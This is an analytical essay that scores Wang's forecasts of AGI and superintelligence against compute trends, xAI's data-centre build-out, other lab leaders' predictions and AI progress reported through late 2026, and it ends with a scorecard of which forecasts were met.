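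Bringing a forecast forward from 2029 to 2025 could be a sensible response to better models. Moving it from 2025 to 2026 as 2025 ran out is harder to justify, because the date stayed about a year away while a year went by. Gizmodo pointed out that the prospect of AGI helps Musk attract investment, and reported that he had told staff xAI had access to $20 billion to $30 billion in funding a year. Musk could still be right about 2026, but his incentives are a good reason not to count a date Wang relayed from him as independent support for Wang.

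The heads of other laboratories have mostly given later dates. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a date closer to Wang's. He wrote in an essay, covered by Fortune (2026) in January 2026, that "powerful AI", which he likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive in one to two years. Wang expects clear superintelligence at roughly the same time, but Amodei gave the date as the earliest likely one, while Wang gave it as the point when debate about it would end.

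### Why Wang's dates moved

In spring 2022, Wang's margins around Kurzweil's dates put the singularity in 2035 at the earliest. Less than three years later, he announced that it was under way. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between and may have changed his mind.

In February 2025 Wang gave a different reason, the growth of computing power. He dated the latest and fastest stage of that growth to April 2024, when xAI began to expand its computing and GPT-4 was already a year old. His 2023 posts show that he was paying attention to GPT-4, but the opinions in them belonged to Bubeck, Goertzel and Thompson. He may well have concluded from the models that more computing would be enough to produce AGI, which he had not assumed in his early writing, but he did not offer this as an explanation for the ladder.

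Musk's influence is easier to see. Two months after Musk's forecast of "next year", Wang first predicted technical AGI for about 2025. Seven months later, he predicted that Musk's next model would reach debatable AGI, citing the growth of Musk's computing power. Wang may have reached the same dates independently, but his forecasts since 2024 depend heavily on Musk's companies doing what Musk says they will.

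Part of the shift from 2035 to 2025 also comes from an easier target, since a debatable AGI requires much less than a machine that merges with everyone's brain. The easier target can't explain the 2027 date for clear superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition is at least as demanding as what Kurzweil expects in 2029.

Not everyone who followed the same models moved their dates. Fortune reported in 2025 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had for decades given 2028 as his median forecast for AGI. He was still close to that date in November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Someone who already expected AGI in the late 2020s could take ChatGPT as a sign that progress was on schedule.

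## The computing argument behind Wang's dates, and how they have fared

Wang based his February 2025 claim that the singularity had started on three growth rates. The slowest is Moore's law, under which chips roughly double in power every two years. He put the growth of computing for AI in general at five times a year, and the growth of Musk's xAI, the fastest of the three, at 11 to 15 times every six to nine months. He compared the growth such rates would produce over six years.

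| Growth rate | Growth in one year | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| AI computing, 5 times a year | 5 times | 15,625 times |
| xAI, 11 times every nine months | 24 times | 214 million times |
| xAI, 15 times every six months | 225 times | 130 trillion times |

His figure of 15,625 for the middle rate is correct, and the rate is reasonable. The computing used to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an evidence review that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026.

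The top of Wang's range for xAI is an increase of about 214 million times, based on his slower growth rate for the company. His faster rate gives a number 600,000 times larger. Neither rate could last six years, so they can only describe a short burst of building. xAI started with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, and 214 million times as many would be about 2,700 chips for every person on Earth.

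### From 100,000 chips to all human brains

Wang measures computing power in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. His projection starts at 4×10²⁰ FLOPS, the speed he gives for xAI's first 100,000 H100s, and rises to 2×10²² by the end of 2025 and 10²⁵ in 2027 or 2028. He takes 10²⁵ FLOPS to be the combined capacity of all human brains.

The first step is a 50-fold increase, from ten times as many chips, each five times as fast. The second is a 500-fold increase. At a growth rate of 11-fold every nine months, xAI would complete the second step in just under two years, which fits Wang's date. At the general rate of fivefold a year, it would take almost four years and end in late 2029.

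Wang assumes 10 million chips will be running at the end of the second step. Each would need to run at 10¹⁸ FLOPS, 50 times the speed he assumes for a chip at the end of 2025. He had counted on a fivefold gain from the H100 to its successors, so the gain he needs within two or three years is ten times as large.

The number of chips is easier to believe. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to build about 13 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. They think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. In 2025 their research firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that 200 megawatts could power about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At that rate, 13 gigawatts would power about 7 million. If SpaceX builds anything like this, Wang's 10 million chips will have been a decent guess, but the chips still wouldn't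 be fast enough.

### What xAI actually built

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. It estimated that by January 2026 xAI's two large sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents each. At Wang's figure for the speed of an H100, the two sites together come to 2.2×10²¹ FLOPS, about a ninth of his forecast for the end of 2025. Wang counts newer chips at a lower precision that makes them look faster. Doing the same here might double the total, which would still be less than a quarter of his forecast.

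Colossus 2 had grown to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which projects 1.8 million for early 2027. The two sites' combined computing capacity grew almost fourteenfold between September 2024 and August 2026, or just under fourfold a year. That is slower than the rate Wang gave for AI computing in general, and far slower than the one he gave for xAI.

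xAI isn't far ahead of everyone else either. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record for the largest AI data centre since Colossus 1 opened, and the record has doubled every seven months. By November 2026 an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses was larger than Colossus 2 by power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Anthropic also uses Colossus 1 and shares Colossus 2, so some of the computing that Wang expected to carry Grok to AGI now serves a competitor.

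If the computing power of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 10²⁵ FLOPS in early 2033, about five years after Wang's date. Even 2033 may be optimistic, because 80,000 Hours expects spending and the research workforce to hit limits around 2030.

The world's AI chips totaled just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is about 6×10²² FLOPS on Wang's scale, and he expects about 170 times as much, or 10²⁵ FLOPS, by 2028. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion, which works out to 124 billion operations per second per dollar, close to the 135 billion that Kurzweil gave in 2024. At Colossus 2's price per FLOPS, 10²⁵ FLOPS would cost about $80 trillion.

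### Two errors in the units

Wang also compares the H100 clusters with an older supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, and makes two mistakes. One is that he gives Tianhe-2's speed as 3.4×10¹⁷ FLOPS, which is ten times too high. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) lists it at 33.86 petaflops, or 3.4×10¹⁶ FLOPS.

The other mistake concerns precision. Tianhe-2's score comes from a test called Linpack, in which the computer solves a huge set of equations using 64-bit numbers, accurate to about 16 digits. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Wang describes his H100 speed as 4-bit, where a number can take only 16 values, but NVIDIA lists no 4-bit speed for the H100. Its 3,958 teraFLOPS, which rounds to Wang's 4×10¹⁵, is the 8-bit speed, and the same chip reaches at most 67 teraFLOPS at 64 bits.

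Even the 8-bit figure is a best case, because it assumes "sparsity", in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100*.

A fair comparison would use the same benchmark for both machines. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood estimates that 100,000 H100s would reach about 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOPS on Linpack. That is about 110 times Tianhe-2's speed, while Wang's numbers imply about 1,200 times. His inflated figure for Tianhe-2 partly offsets the exaggeration, and correcting only that figure would have raised the ratio to about 12,000.

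The low-precision figure is suitable for AI, since 8-bit speed is what matters to someone running a language model. But plotting it on the same curve as 64-bit speeds exaggerates the growth, because part of the increase comes from switching to easier arithmetic.

### Does enough computing give a date for AGI?

Even if xAI reached 10²⁵ FLOPS in 2028, that would not bring Kurzweil's milestone forward by 20 years. Wang's comparison with all human brains uses Kurzweil's way of counting, but Kurzweil's own total is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2049, whereas Wang's figure is for data centres costing many billions of dollars. Wang's figure is closer to the amount Kurzweil expected the world to add every year from the early 2030s, which he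 did not count as the singularity.

The bigger problem is that we can't tell from the total what the machines can do. By Kurzweil's lower estimate for one brain, Tianhe-2 had the capacity of three people, and xAI's first 100,000 chips had the capacity of 40,000. Neither was an AGI. If 40,000 brains' worth of computing was not enough in 2024, there is no obvious reason to expect AGI at a billion brains' worth rather than a million. The projection supports a forecast of more computing, but Wang needs another argument to forecast AGI.

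In 2024, Wang appealed to a comment that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made that April about Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta had trained the smallest of them, with 8 billion adjustable numbers, on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). This was about 75 times the amount given by the usual rule for a model of that size, and the model was still improving when Meta stopped. Karpathy concluded that the models people use every day are undertrained by a factor of perhaps 100 to 1,000.

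"Undertrained" here means that a model would keep getting better with more training, not that its developers had made a mistake. The usual rule is for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, and past a certain point a bigger model is a better use of that computing than more text for a small one. The gains also shrink as training goes on, so a thousand times the training does not make a model a thousand times better. The public web probably contains less usable text than a hundred times Meta's 15 trillion tokens.

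Wang was right that there was a lot of room left. But 80,000 Hours attributes much of the progress since then to a different kind of training, in which developers give a model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics puzzles, and adjust it to reason more like the attempts that succeeded. Those attempts then become training material for the next model, which eases the shortage of text. Ordinary training still helps, and a larger initial training run is the leading explanation for why Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the trend.

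The undertraining argument supports spending more on training, but it gives no date for AGI, because nobody knew in 2024 how capable a fully trained model would be. Such a model could have levelled off well below human ability on some tasks and far exceeded it on others, which is roughly how things look now.

### Recursive self-improvement with people involved

Wang also claims that recursive self-improvement has already begun, with humans still taking part. This is true but weak, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and Kurzweil built his law of accelerating returns on that fact. Self-improvement will bring AGI closer only if AI takes over enough of the work to speed up research noticeably and each improvement makes the next one come faster.

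OpenAI published some of the best evidence on this in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November 2026. In October its agents finished, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

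Even with a doubling in seven months, the tasks that agents can't do limit how much faster the whole laboratory can go. If agents did 46% of all its work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 54% as long, which is less than twice as fast. For the laboratory to go ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work instantly. The real share is hard to know, since OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over.

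80,000 Hours thinks that a strong enough feedback loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one, and could take AI from nearly AGI to far beyond it in months. That would make the later part of Wang's timetable plausible again. But such a loop would have to start first, and no one can work out when it will from the existence of a loop with people in it.

### How the forecasts have done

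Most of Wang's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, and the ones about hardware are the easiest to score.

Wang expected xAI to have about a million AI chips by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Colossus 1 had at most 280,000 chips, if none was slower than an H100, and Colossus 2 probably had about 110,000, for a total of at most about 390,000. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that the added chips would bring the total close to 1.44 million, which implies that about 780,000 were already running. If the company kept to its plan, it passed a million about a year later than Wang expected.

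Wang's forecast of driverless taxis in the second half of 2025 presumably concerned Tesla, because Waymo had been running taxis without drivers for years. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising in each car, and gave its first rides without one in January 2026. Wang was off by only a few weeks, though the service was very small. Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab was still not picking up passengers in June 2026, according to a news item published alongside *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* (Molla, 2026).

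Tesla's robots are much further behind Wang's forecast. He expected about 10,000 of them to be doing useful factory work in 2025 and 100,000 by the end of 2026. Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's factories were not yet using its Optimus robot in any material way.

| Wang's forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI has a million chips | End of 2025 | Wrong, by about a year |
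| Grok 4 is debatable AGI | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Unsupervised robotaxis | End of 2025 | Wrong for Tesla, by a few weeks |
| 10,000 useful Tesla robots | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| 100,000 Tesla robots | End of 2026 | Very unlikely |
| Clear AGI | End of 2026 | Not met, with under four weeks left |
| Clear superintelligence | 2027 | Open |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Elon Musk, who heads the company, apparently did not consider it AGI. He said that September that he had never thought xAI had a chance of AGI before Grok 5, so it is generous to call Grok 4's status as AGI "debatable".

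### Clear AGI in 2026

The strongest evidence for Wang's forecasts comes from mathematics. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof made with AI of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, appeared the same month.

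This was faster than even sympathetic forecasters expected. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours reviewer predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had nearly solved the set by September 2026. The length of coding and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete now doubles every four months, compared with every seven months before 2024.

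In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on something close to an ordinary office job. It gave them tasks from its own staff's work and graded their output by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although anyone who had seen the results described above in 2015 would probably have assumed that the machine behind them could do such a job.

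OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

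The test proves little by Thompson's standard of the median human, because Epoch AI's staff are skilled researchers and many people would fail these tasks too. But Wang's definition requires it to be *clear* that a machine can do any intellectual task a human can. A model that proves famous theorems but can't tell which of its findings matter doesn't qualify. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. 80,000 Hours judges that AI is further from human level in most other fields. Wang's label for 2025, "debatable AGI", describes the end of 2026 much better.

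The two DeepMind founders who give dates also think AGI is still to come. In November 2026 Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. By "Minimal AGI" he means AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, who requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, gave a forecast in October that works out to late 2028 or 2029. As a test of this higher standard, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity.

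Hassabis's forecast has moved much closer to Wang's. According to 80,000 Hours, Hassabis was saying in autumn 2024 that AGI could come in "as soon as 10 years". His current forecast matches the late end of Wang's July 2024 range, so Wang's forecasts would look better now if he had kept his allowance for delay in the 2025 ladder.

Wang's forecast of clear superintelligence in 2027 still has a year left. AI may already have passed the best humans in parts of mathematics, but Bostrom's definition requires much more. Legg gives a 65% chance that just minimal AGI will exist by the end of 2027. If his estimate is right, Wang will probably be wrong about superintelligence as well, unless AI research speeds up sharply in the coming months.
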